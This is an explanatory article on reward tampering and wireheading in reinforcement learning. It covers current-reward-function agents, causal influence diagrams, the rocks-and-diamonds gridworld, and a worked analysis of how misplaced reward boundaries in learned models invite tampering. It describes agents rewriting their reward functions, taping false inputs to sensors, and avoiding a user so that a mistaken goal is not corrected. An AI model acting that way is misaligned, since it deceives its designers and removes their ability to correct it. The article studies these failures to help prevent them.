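# Locating the reward function in a learned world model: agents that plan with their current reward function

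## Agents that judge plans by their current reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. Designers decide what earns reward and hope that the agent will earn the most by doing the job they have in mind.

Usually a program on a nearby computer computes the reward, and that computer is part of the world the agent acts on. A capable agent might therefore get more reward by changing the program than by doing the job. Researchers call this reward tampering. An older name, wireheading, recalls 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a button instead of eating.

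One proposed remedy is a current-reward-function agent, which predicts the future each plan would bring about and scores that future with the reward function it has when it plans. The agent scores a plan to rewrite its reward function with the old function, so the rewrite itself adds nothing to the plan's score.

To judge plans by its current reward function, an agent needs a boundary in its world model between the reward function and the world it evaluates. In a toy problem, the designer specifies this boundary by hand. An agent that learns its model from data has to find the boundary itself, and may put it in the wrong place.

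### States, world models and latent variables

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. A fixed transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state, based only on S_t and A_t. What counts as the state depends on the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) suggest using the positions of the dirt and obstacles in the house for a robot vacuum cleaner, and the state of the entire physical universe for an agent acting in the wider world.

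Few agents know the transition function in advance, so a planning agent can learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and use it to simulate courses of action. Few agents observe the whole state either, so the model may contain latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers but never observes directly. For example, a vacuum cleaner's model might estimate the amount of dirt under the sofa, which its camera does not show.

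The reward function can be latent too. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents an agent that does not know what earns reward by adding a hidden parameter to the reward function. The agent has to infer the parameter's value from past states, actions and rewards.

### Three things called reward

Suppose the designers of the vacuum cleaner want a clean floor. They write a program that reads the camera image and gives one point for each step when the floor looks clean. The reward signal is the number that reaches the agent. The implemented reward function is the process that produces that number, here the program and the computer that runs it. The intended reward function would reward exactly the task the designers want, and it may exist only as an idea in their heads.

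An agent can get high reward without doing the intended task in several ways. In reward function tampering, it changes the reward function itself. An agent that receives wireless software updates, for example, might design its own update that always returns the maximum reward. In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it false information, for example by taping a picture of a clean floor over the camera. In gaming, the agent exploits a poor statement of the job, for example by sweeping the dirt under the sofa. Everitt and colleagues leave gaming out of their analysis unless it also involves a tampered input.

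A reward function that can change can be written as a fixed formula R with a changeable setting Θ, called the reward parameter. The reward signal at step t is R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state and Θ_t is the setting at that step. The intended reward function uses the setting Θ_*, so the intended reward for the same state is R(S_t; Θ_*). An agent that tampers with its reward function changes Θ_t to a value the designers did not intend.

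### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may causally influence Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision means the agent knows X when it decides.

The main use of these diagrams is to look for instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to reward. Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X is on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Otherwise, either the agent can't change X or changing X doesn't affect its reward.

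*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves the second half for problems with a single decision. It shows that at least one way of filling in a graph's probabilities and payoffs gives the agent an incentive to intervene on X if and only if a directed path leads from X to a utility node in a reduced version of the graph. Because Y may not depend on X even when an arrow runs from X to Y, a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one.

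When an agent can change its own reward function, the diagram contains the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, in which the current action alters the next reward parameter, which alters the next reward. The designers want the agent to use the path A_1 → S_2 → R_2 instead, in which reward comes from improving the state of the world.

### The two objectives

Take an agent that plans at step k for the steps up to m. A standard agent maximises the expected value of

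Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over t = k+1, …, m.

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over t = k+1, …, m.

The formulas differ in one subscript. The first scores the state at step t with the reward function in place at step t, while the second scores every state with the reward function in place at the time of planning.

In an invented example, the vacuum cleaner has ten steps left. It can clean the floor in four steps, leaving the floor clean for the other six, and both formulas give this plan 6 points. It can instead spend one step rewriting its program to give 100 points for any state, then sit idle on a dirty floor for nine steps. The first formula gives that plan 900 points, and the second gives it 0.

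Under the second formula, the diagram has no arrows from later reward parameters to the rewards. Every reward depends on Θ_k instead, and the agent had Θ_k before it chose A_k, so neither A_k nor any later action can change it.

One path from the reward parameter to reward remains. The agent at step k+1 will plan with Θ_{k+1}, so changing the reward function affects the agent's later actions and, through them, the states that the current function scores. An agent might spend the morning on one goal and the afternoon undoing that work, which is called time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent accounts for this when it plans and may have reason to protect its current reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, and under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions it has no reason to influence that function.

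All of this is about agents that optimise reward or act as if they did. An agent that has finished training may run with fixed settings and receive no reward. Everitt and colleagues accept that its utility is then "a kind of fiction", but they still use the concept because they expect it to predict behaviour.

### Using a function and mentioning it

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the difference between the two kinds of agent to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the city's name, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. A standard agent maximises "the function in the utility module", which means whatever function the module holds, so the agent can benefit from putting a different one there. An agent that plans with its current reward function maximises the function that is in the module when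 it plans, so it gains nothing by replacing it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same point with a reward button. The programmers press the button when the agent does something they like, and a clever agent will try to seize it. They could build the button into the agent as a sealed box, even an intelligent box that punishes attempts to interfere with it, but an agent that seeks high output from the box still has a motive to break in. If the agent instead uses the actual box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans, the box also evaluates the plan to hack it, and that plan gets no special credit. Daniel Dewey named such agents observation-utility maximisers.

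Demski calls the problem this design solves the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when nobody has a reward function to install in the agent. If the goal is to satisfy a human, the standard of success is in the human, and the agent can only refer to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking the drug. An agent that had correctly located value in the human might hand out the drug, because people on it are easy to satisfy. They think the use/mention comparison may be the right explanation here too, but add that it suggests no obvious solution.

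The easy problem can also turn back into the hard one. An agent may have its utility function but be unable to compute it, for instance because the function depends on what an ideal human society would decide after long deliberation. The agent then has to reason about the function's value, and Demski points out that the agent's own choices could become entangled with its conclusion.

### Early versions

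Schmidhuber (2003) described this rule before it had its name. In *Gödel Machines*, a program may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite yields more utility than continuing to search for a better one. The program may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering.

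Judging plans by the current reward function protects only what that function covers, though. In Schmidhuber's typical example, utility is the expected sum of future reward inputs. He remarks that in some environments the machine would do best to repeat one pleasure-giving action forever and delete most of its software.

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) considered the case where the designers cannot write down the utility function. His value learners start with an account of what counts as evidence about the function and learn the function from that evidence as they go. They keep the learning that makes reinforcement learning attractive but do not maximise reward.

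In the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. The reinforcement learner programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. It does so by the time it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without the box; for r = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds. A second agent, with a fixed goal written into its utility function, also uses the box. Its utility depends only on observations, so a short run of fake ones counts as success. Of the four agents compared, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box. A footnote adds that the Gödel machine's proof requirement would not prevent it from using the box.

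### Three ways to value a self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the fullest early comparison in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action has two parts: a move in the world and a choice of the utility function (or the policy, the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can rewrite itself at any time and in almost any way. They deliberately exaggerate this power so that any guarantee that holds for this agent also holds for agents less able to modify themselves. They define three value functions, which differ in how they score the future and in whose choices they assume will shape it.

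| Value function | Scores the future with | Expects later actions from | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the later utility function | either policy | encourages it | an agent that only tries to survive |
| Ignorant | the present utility function | the present policy | indifferent | accidental self-damage |
| Realistic | the present utility function | the later policy | discourages it | resistance to correction |

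Switching to a utility function that returns 1 in every situation is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent. With a discount factor γ, which shrinks the weight of each later step, the switch gives a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. The ignorant agent assigns exactly equal value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it has no reason to avoid modifications that damage it. If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will only switch to policies that also act optimally by its first utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The realistic agent corresponds to the TI-considering agent, and the ignorant agent to the TI-ignoring one.

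The theorem for the realistic agent assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on the self-modifications. Under this assumption, the designers don't need to include a penalty for self-modification in the goal. However, the agent will also resist repairs to a badly specified goal, and it may switch off its own value learning or exploration.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to "return 1". The hedonistic agent types the command, but the realistic agent does not, because a future self that values every position equally will play worse chess.

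### What the agent has to find in its model

The chess agent's original utility function was "return the last reward received". The realistic agent leaves that function alone, but Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not stop it from altering the chess program to give reward for games it has not won. The agent is still judging plans by its current utility function, because that function is only one line of code and treats the chess program as part of the environment. If the utility function also included the chess program, the agent would judge the same hack by the present program and would gain nothing from it.

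To apply the rule, an agent has to find the part of its model that holds Θ_k, fix it at its current value, and run the resulting function on imagined states, an ability known as query access. Everitt and colleagues assume that the implemented reward function can be queried at will. They remarked in 2019 that the scheme is easiest to build when the agent knows the reward parameter, but a learned model may not contain a variable labeled as that parameter.

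A model can also be valid in a weaker sense and still misrepresent the agent's incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021) includes pairs of diagrams that both validly represent the same situation under an older, weaker notion of causality, but only the diagram with the full causal structure gets the agent's incentives right. For a learned model, this raises the questions of which part is the reward function and what the agent will do if it holds the wrong part fixed.

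## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, where the designer labels the reward function

In the simplest case, the designer marks the boundary of the reward function by hand, so nobody has to find it. Everitt and colleagues use a gridworld, a small board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time, with one diamond, three rocks and a goal area in the top right corner. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. At every step it earns one point for each diamond in the goal area and loses one point for each rock there, so it should push the diamond in early and leave the rocks outside.

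On this board the agent cannot affect the rule for rewards. Example 2 of the paper puts the rule on the board as well. Two extra tiles hold the reward parameters Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, and the reward at step t is

R_t = Θ_diamond · (number of diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (number of rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and it changes sign when the agent steps on its tile. The tiles represent the computer that runs the reward program in a real system, and stepping on one represents hacking that computer.

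The board also has a user, who wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended setting is (1, −1), with the diamond parameter written first. The tiles start with a wrong setting that rewards the agent for rocks. If the agent goes to the user, the user corrects the tiles. In the first version of the paper, from 2019, the tiles start with the intended setting, so the example shows only how an agent might spoil a good reward function. The later version also shows how an agent responds to an attempt to fix a bad one.

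This table gives the reward for a single step under the intended setting, under its exact reverse, and with both parameters at 1.

| In the goal area | Intended (1, −1) | Reversed (−1, 1) | Both positive (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One rock | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One diamond and one rock | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two rocks | −2 | 2 | 2 |

### What the three agents do

An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to 1, so that every object in the goal area earns it a point, and collects everything. The intended reward function gives zero for a goal area with the diamond and one rock, and less for each additional rock.

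An optimal TI-considering agent gathers rocks and avoids the user. It evaluates the future with its current reward function, which rewards rocks, and predicts that after a correction it would gather diamonds instead, which is worse by that reward function. Although the agent has no incentive to raise its reward by stepping on the tiles, it does have an incentive to keep the user from correcting the designers' mistake.

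An optimal TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. It starts with the same wrong setting and at first also plans to gather rocks, but it doesn't count a correction as a loss, so it does nothing to avoid one. Once the user corrects the tiles, the agent plans with the new setting.

This good result depends on the correction reaching the agent, which has no more reason to look for the user than to avoid them. The agent also takes no care to avoid accidents. In the first version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues note that it will walk across the parameter tiles if they lie on its shortest path, even though this reverses its goal. The designers could add a penalty for walking on the tiles, since they know which tiles to penalise in this gridworld. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether designers could write such a penalty for a more complicated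 environment.

Ideally, an agent would accept the user's corrections and guard its reward function against accidents and attackers. To do both, it must recognise which changes come from the user. A change of sign on a tile looks the same whoever caused it, so the agent needs to know more than the tile's current value.

The paper's direct learning agent has some of this extra knowledge. It treats the intended function as a latent variable and the user's correction as evidence about it. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. But it never observes the intended function, so it cannot learn from its own data how corrections relate to that function. The designers have to specify this relation, and if they specify it wrongly, the agent may ignore a good correction.

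### The planning algorithms

Everitt and colleagues give pseudocode for all three agents. Each agent uses a world model to look for the best policy, but the models have to predict different things.

The standard agent's model predicts rewards. For every possible policy, the agent adds up the rewards it expects from now to the last step, m, and then takes the action given by the policy with the highest total. If the model has learned that stepping on a tile leads to more reward, the agent favours policies that step on it.

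The TI-ignoring agent's model only has to predict states. The agent reads the current parameter, predicts the states that each policy would lead to, and scores them all with that parameter. At the next step, it reads the parameter again and plans again.

The TI-considering agent needs a model that predicts both future states and future parameters. It plans by backwards induction, which means that it works out the last decision first and then moves back one step at a time. For each step k, and for every combination of state, parameter and action, it computes the expected value

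Q*(s_k, θ_k, a_k) = E[Σ R(S_i; θ_k)], summed over i = k+1, …, m,

on the assumption that it will follow the policies it has already worked out for the later steps. The best action at step k is the one with the highest Q*. The parameter enters this calculation twice. The present value θ_k scores the future, while the predicted later values determine what the agent will do in that future.

The three calculations can lead to different choices. As an invented example, suppose the tiles are set to (−1, 1) and the agent has three routes.

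- The route past the user leaves time to push in one object, which then stays in the goal area for three steps.
- A detour around the user also leaves time for one object, which stays for two steps.
- The route across the diamond tile changes the setting to (1, 1) and leaves time to push in a rock, a diamond or both, for two steps.

| Route | Setting afterwards | What the agent then pushes in | Standard score | TI-considering score | TI-ignoring score | Intended score |
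|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | (1, −1) | the diamond | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Around the user | (−1, 1) | a rock | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Across the diamond tile | (1, 1) | both | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The standard agent crosses the tile because that route brings in the most reward. The TI-considering agent goes around the user because it correctly predicts what it would push in after each route and scores the result with the old setting. The TI-ignoring agent expects to push in a rock whichever way it goes, so it takes the quickest route, which goes past the user. It meets the user and ends up pushing in the diamond. If the detour had been quicker, it would have pushed in a rock and never met the user.

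### Three assumptions and three claims

The causal influence diagram for Example 2 has a state, a reward parameter and a reward at each of three steps, and the agent acts at the first two. The standard agent can gain reward along the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, in which its action affects the reward parameter through the tiles. Claim 1 is that standard agents may have an instrumental goal to tamper with their reward function. Some don't, such as an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because it can't get more reward by tampering.

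For the two current-reward-function agents, Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions about the implemented reward function.

The reward function is assumed to be **private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This removes the path A_1 → Θ_2 → S_3 → R_3, in which the agent changes its parameter, the parameter directly changes the world, and the current reward function assigns a high reward to the result. The assumption holds on the board because the tiles don't move any rocks. It can fail if others can read the agent's reward function. For example, a trading partner might sign a contract only with an agent that is rewarded for keeping promises, and the agent might then change its reward function to get the contract.

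**It is uninformative.** The agent can't learn anything useful from the reward parameter about how the rest of the world will develop. Suppose instead that the user will later carry unwanted objects off the board. The user's wishes then influence both the tiles and the future state, so the tiles are evidence about what will happen to the rocks. Even a TI-ignoring agent could use that evidence when it chooses A_2, so it could have a reason at step 1 to influence Θ_2 and make the evidence clearer. The path would be A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, with the tiles used only as evidence. If the tiles carry no such information, the agent doesn't have this motive.

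**The reward function is state-based**, meaning that it scores the state S_t and not the later parameters. This removes the direct path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2 from the current-reward-function agent's diagram. The gridworld's formula meets this condition because it counts only the objects in the goal area. A function that also gave a point for a positive number on the rock tile would not be state-based.

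The TI-considering agent's diagram still has a path through the tiles, because Θ_2 determines the goal that A_2 is chosen to pursue. Claim 2 is that this agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no such path, and Claim 3 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

Claim 3 does not depend on how capable the agent is. A more capable agent may find more ways to reach the tiles, but it has no more reason to use them. The claim does depend on the diagram, because all three assumptions treat Θ as a separate variable in it. Someone has to decide that the two tiles are Θ and the rest of the board is S.

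### The same board without labels

Someone who did not know what the tiles were for could describe the board as an ordinary Markov decision process. They would write the full state as the pair (S_t, Θ_t), which simply lists what is on every tile, and define one reward function for full states:

R̄(S_t, Θ_t) = R(S_t; Θ_t).

In this description, the function R̄ never changes, so stepping on a parameter tile is an ordinary useful move, like picking up a key that opens a room full of diamonds. The standard agent behaves exactly as before, but nothing in the description marks its behaviour as tampering. Everitt and colleagues accept this, noting that a standard decision process cannot settle whether an agent is tampering, because the answer depends on which part of the environment people interpret as the reward function.

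The paper's definition of tampering also depends on what the user expects. The user expects certain conditions to hold, under which the implemented reward function will come to match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of those conditions fail. An agent that goes to the user to have the tiles corrected is therefore not tampering, even though this changes the reward function, but an agent that reaches the same setting by stepping on both tiles may well be tampering.

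In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that wireheading is not a natural category. In his example, a human tester presses a button when an AI seems to behave well, and the AI's reward depends only on the button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, then the same software is doing what its developers want when it plays the same trick.

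Armstrong's later post *Defining AI wireheading* also defines wireheading relative to the goal, but adds a measuring system. People want to optimise some property of the world, which the measuring system estimates. The AI wireheads if it takes control of the measuring system instead of optimising the property. Everitt summarised this definition as "tampering with goal measurement".

Neither account says that people can label the world however they like. If the user wants diamonds, stepping on the rock tile does not bring any. But this fact concerns the user's wishes, which an agent that observes only the board and the reward signal cannot access directly. Even if the agent perfectly modeled how the board works and how much reward each full state earns, it would not know from this which tiles the designer regards as the reward function.

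*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) compares the framework of Everitt and colleagues with Armstrong's own. For agents that learn their reward function from feedback, Everitt and colleagues split each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, which the agent uses to learn the reward function. Armstrong's framework leaves observations whole and uses a rule that assigns each reward function a probability of being the correct one, given the full history of actions and observations. He shows that this rule carries the same information as the learning process in the other framework. The designer can avoid splitting the observations, but still has to supply a rule for what counts as evidence about the reward function.

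### Does query access make the labels unnecessary?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader worried that the model would not apply directly to reinforcement learning because it labels and separates the actions that affect the agent's goal, which in reality are a messy subset of the actions that affect the world.

Everitt replied that the agent in the model chooses from its available actions, which change the environment and somehow lead to reward or not. The researchers label one part of the environment "the reward function" as a conceptual tool, to distinguish the effects they want the agent to use from those they don't. He argued that the method does not rely on this distinction, because it needs only query access to the reward function, which designers could easily give to an agent that is part of its own environment.

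This works well when the reward function is an ordinary program with a known kind of input. The vacuum cleaner's designers, for instance, can copy its reward program into the planner, and the agent can run the copy on every camera image it predicts. Hacking the original program would not change the copy's output. The agent doesn't need to identify the computer that runs the original.

In this example, however, the designers have already done some of the labelling by choosing what the program takes as input. On the board, the agent could have query access to R̄, the function that scores full states. If the agent runs R̄ on the full state it predicts for step t, it gets R̄(S_t, Θ_t), the reward that a standard agent maximises. To plan as a current-reward-function agent at step k, it must instead compute R̄(S_t, θ_k) by replacing the predicted reward parameters in that state with the present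 ones. It can do this only if it knows which entries in the full state are the reward parameters. If it replaces the wrong entries, it will score its plans wrongly.

The chess agent whose utility function was "return the last reward received" has the same problem. Query access to that function doesn't remove the agent's incentive to hack the chess program, because the hack changes the function's input.

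In the first version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues explicitly say that, when the reward function can change, query access corresponds to telling the agent how the full state divides into S_t and Θ_t. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, an accompanying blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes the same step for the gridworld, where the designers can give the agent query access by labelling certain coloured cells, that is, by specifying how those cells describe the reward function.

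The reward function's input also has to match the way the agent's model describes the world. An agent whose model predicts only the colours of pixels can't use a function that counts diamonds unless something translates the pixels into diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the reward function on the agent's internal representation, or defining it in terms of the agent's observations.

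The TI-considering agent also needs predictions of future reward parameters, which query access to the present reward function does not provide. With a copy of the formula and its present values, the agent can calculate how good a goal area full of rocks is, but it can't predict that a certain tile, or a conversation with the user, will change those values. For that, its world model has to represent the reward parameter as something in the world, predict how it changes, and connect it to the agent's own later decisions. If the model lacks this connection, the agent will choose the same routes as a TI-ignoring agent and do no more to protect its reward function.

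Everitt's reply is therefore much stronger for the TI-ignoring agent, whose algorithm never predicts a future parameter. If that agent has a fixed program that scores only the proper state, it needs no further label for the reward function inside its world model. But the reply depends on already having such a program. An agent that learns to predict reward from experience may learn what the tiles do along with everything else, and it must separate the reward function from the world before it can hold that function fixed.

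### How the label enters two implementations

The blog post by Everitt and colleagues includes an experiment on a variant of the board modelled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Words on the board state the reward rule, and the agent can change the rule by pushing them. The rule initially rewards diamonds. Because there are more rocks than diamonds, the agent can earn the most by pushing the word "reward" so that the rule rewards rocks, then collecting rocks. A standard learning agent quickly discovered this strategy. A current-reward-function agent left the words alone. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at gathering diamonds.

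The current-reward-function agent in this experiment learned two value functions instead of planning with a world model. One estimated how many rocks would be in the goal area over the long run, and the other how many diamonds. The words on the board determined which one the agent maximised at any moment. The researchers had decided in advance that the agent should count rocks and diamonds, and that the words selected between them. The experiment shows that an agent with this division built in does not tamper on this board, but not whether an agent could have found the division by itself.

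*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a more recent version of the gridworld, in which no tile is labelled for the agent. It adds a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10 per step, while the intended reward still favours diamonds. The agent learns a reward model and a value function from experience. When it receives a reward that differs from the model's prediction, it trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both resulting policies with its current reward model and value function. If learning from the experience would lead to a lower score, the agent discards it.

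Over ten runs, an ordinary learner exploited the switch. The agent with the check did about as well on the intended task as an agent trained directly on the intended reward, even though it was not told which cell was the switch.

However, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent on a safe version of the board without the switch. There it could only learn that rocks are bad, so it later judged rock-gathering policies by that standard. To build the safe version, the researchers had to know what the switch did and remove it. When they tried the method without safe training in another of their gridworlds, the agent exploited the faulty reward just as the ordinary learner did.

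They also tested a simpler agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board, which froze its reward model after the safe training and then learned from every new experience without any check. It too matched the agent trained on the intended reward. The safe training data were therefore enough to keep the agent away from the switch on this board, but the designers had produced those data knowing which part of the board to leave out.

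## The same gridworld when the model draws the boundary wrongly

If nobody labels the tiles, the agent's learned model has to separate the reward parameters from the rest of the board, and it may mistake a small piece of the reward function for part of the board. How much this error matters depends on how much reward the agent could get by tampering, as an invented version of the gridworld shows.

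This time the tiles start at the intended setting, +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Ten steps remain, and the agent chooses between two plans.

- In the honest plan, it pushes the diamond into the goal area, which earns one point per step for eight steps.
- In the tampering plan, it changes the rock parameter to a number K and then pushes in the diamond and one rock, which stay there for six steps.

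On the original board a tile could only change sign, so K would be 1. In a real system the parameter is a number in a computer's memory, and K could be very large.

With K = 1, a standard agent expects 8 points from the honest plan and 6 × (1 + 1) = 12 from tampering, so it tampers. A current-reward-function agent with a correct boundary scores the rock at −1 regardless of what the tile will show later. It therefore gives the tampering plan 6 × (1 − 1) = 0 points and chooses the honest plan.

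### A boundary that runs through the rock parameter

Now suppose that the model splits the rock's weight. A share λ comes from the live tile, meaning the tile as it will stand in the predicted future, and the rest comes from the function the agent stored when it began to plan. After tampering, the agent gives each rock the weight

(1 − λ) · (−1) + λ · K = λ(1 + K) − 1.

The diamond adds 1, so each of the six steps scores λ(1 + K) and the whole plan scores 6λ(1 + K). The honest plan still scores 8, because it leaves the tile alone and brings in no rocks. Tampering therefore wins when

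λ > 8 / (6(1 + K)).

| K | Score of tampering for a standard agent | Share λ above which the mistaken agent tampers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 60 | 0.13 |
| 99 | 600 | 0.013 |
| 999 | 6,000 | 0.0013 |

When K is 1, the model can get more than half of the rock's weight from the wrong place and the agent still works honestly. When K is 99, the agent chooses the tampering plan even if the model gets 98% of the weight from the right place, because the plan scores 12. The plan is worth 0 under the intended reward function for every K.

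Above the threshold, both TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents tamper. Claim 3 does not rule this out for the TI-ignoring agent, because the claim holds only for a state-based reward function, and this model treats part of a reward parameter as state.

The damage also outlasts the original error, because at the next step the agent stores the function again, and the tile now shows K. Even if the model then corrected its boundary, the agent would still give a rock the weight K. A TI-considering agent would also have a reason to avoid the user, who could set the tile back to −1.

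### The same arithmetic for an uncertain agent

A model might be unsure which of the two sources counts, rather than blending them. Let λ be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the live tile counts. Tampering is worth 6(1 + K) if the live tile counts and 0 if the stored function does, so its expected score is 6λ(1 + K), as before. The honest plan is worth 8 either way. If K is 99, an agent that is 98% sure of the correct boundary will still tamper, because tampering has an expected score of 12.

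Unlike a fixed blend, a credence can change with evidence, so an uncertain agent can have a reason to investigate its reward function even when its credence is too low to make it tamper outright. Suppose K = 99 and λ = 0.01, just below the threshold, where tampering scores 6 and honest work scores 8. Suppose also that the agent could use one step to test which hypothesis about its reward was correct. Nine steps would remain, enough for 7 points of honest work or 5 × 100 = 500 points from tampering. Running the test would give an expected score of 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 500 = 11.93, more than the 8 from honest work alone, so the agent would run it and would tamper if the result favoured the live tile.

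### Why the tolerance shrinks

The threshold has a general form. Write H for the score of the honest plan, C for the score of the tampering plan under the stored function, and T for its score under the live one. If the honest plan scores H under both, tampering wins when

λ > (H − C) / (T − C).

Raising K raises T but doesn't change H or C, so the tolerance for error shrinks roughly in proportion to the reward that tampering can bring. This result depends on several assumptions.

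The most important assumptions are that the reward from tampering can grow without limit and that the agent maximises its expected total, so a 1% chance of 600 points is worth 6. If something beyond the agent's reach capped the reward at one point per step, T would be at most 6, less than the 8 points from honest work, and no value of λ would make tampering the better choice. A cap stored on the same computer as the rock parameter would not help, since the agent could change that too.

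The share λ must also stay the same as K grows. A model that ignored any tile value outside the range from −1 to 1 would not become more dangerous when K rose from 1 to 99.

The exact threshold depends on how many points the agent gives up by tampering. In the example, tampering uses up two of the eight steps in which the diamond could earn points. A third plan would be to push the diamond in first and use only the leftover time to tamper and add a rock. This plan would give up none of the diamond's points, so the agent would prefer to tamper as soon as λ exceeded 1/(1 + K), which is 0.5 for K = 1 and 0.01 for K = 99.

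More time has a similar effect. With n steps left, the two original plans score n − 2 without tampering and (n − 4)λ(1 + K) with it. For K = 1 and n = 6, they tie even at λ = 1, so tampering cannot score higher. With 100 steps left, tampering scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.51.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this kind of problem in general. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. For discounted problems, it derives a safe horizon within which an imperfect model avoids a relaxed form of this reversal.

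Even well below the threshold for tampering, the mistaken agent can rank two plans in the wrong order. With K = 99 and λ = 0.01, it scores tampering at 6 and a lazy plan, which gets the diamond in for only the last five steps, at 5. The intended function scores them at 0 and 5. This reversal does no harm as long as the agent also finds the honest plan, which it scores at 8, but an agent that found only the other two plans would tamper.

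Errors like this are hard to rule out. The paper proves that if policies may change from step to step, any two transition models that order the policies differently must rank at least one pair in opposite orders, as long as neither model ranks all policies equally. For errors in the reward function, which includes λ, the paper restates an earlier theorem with a similar conclusion for any sufficiently rich set of policies.

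### What counts as a small error

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how wrong an agent's estimates can be when it plans with an imperfect model. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward for any state, let ε_T measure the largest error in the predicted transitions, and let γ be the discount factor. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the estimated value of a policy is off by at most

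1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. No tighter bound is possible. If the agent follows the policy that looks best in its model, it loses at most twice this amount compared with the truly best policy.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma's older form that errors in predicted reward are less severe than errors in predicted transitions, whose effect grows with the square of the planning horizon. But this comparison assumes errors of the same size. In the λ example the transitions are perfect, so the formula reduces to ε_R/(1 − γ), which for a fixed γ depends only on the reward error ε_R.

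At the threshold for K = 99, only 1.3% of the rock's weight comes from the wrong place, but the predicted reward for a goal area with a diamond and a rock is off by λ(1 + K) = 1.33 points per step. An honest step is worth only 1 point. If every reward is divided by 100 to fit the scale from 0 to 1, the error is still larger than the reward for an honest step, at 0.0133 against 0.01.

The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states in which somebody has changed the tile. If nobody has changed it, the live tile and the stored function agree and the model's error is zero, so a designer who tested the model only in those states would find no error.

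*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a guarantee with the same dependence for corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept shutdown and correction. The paper first shows that no single reward function, summed over time, can secure all the usual requirements of corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. Each of these environments includes an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the best ordinary reward.

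Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate utility functions. Four reward safe conduct, such as deferring to the human, and their weights are large enough to outweigh the fifth, a bounded reward for the task. In the single-step case, the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times an error term, which combines the agent's planning error with the largest error in its learned utility over all possible histories. A fixed share λ does not keep that largest error fixed, because the error in the score grows with K. Bounding the task reward helps only if the bound still holds after the agent tampers.

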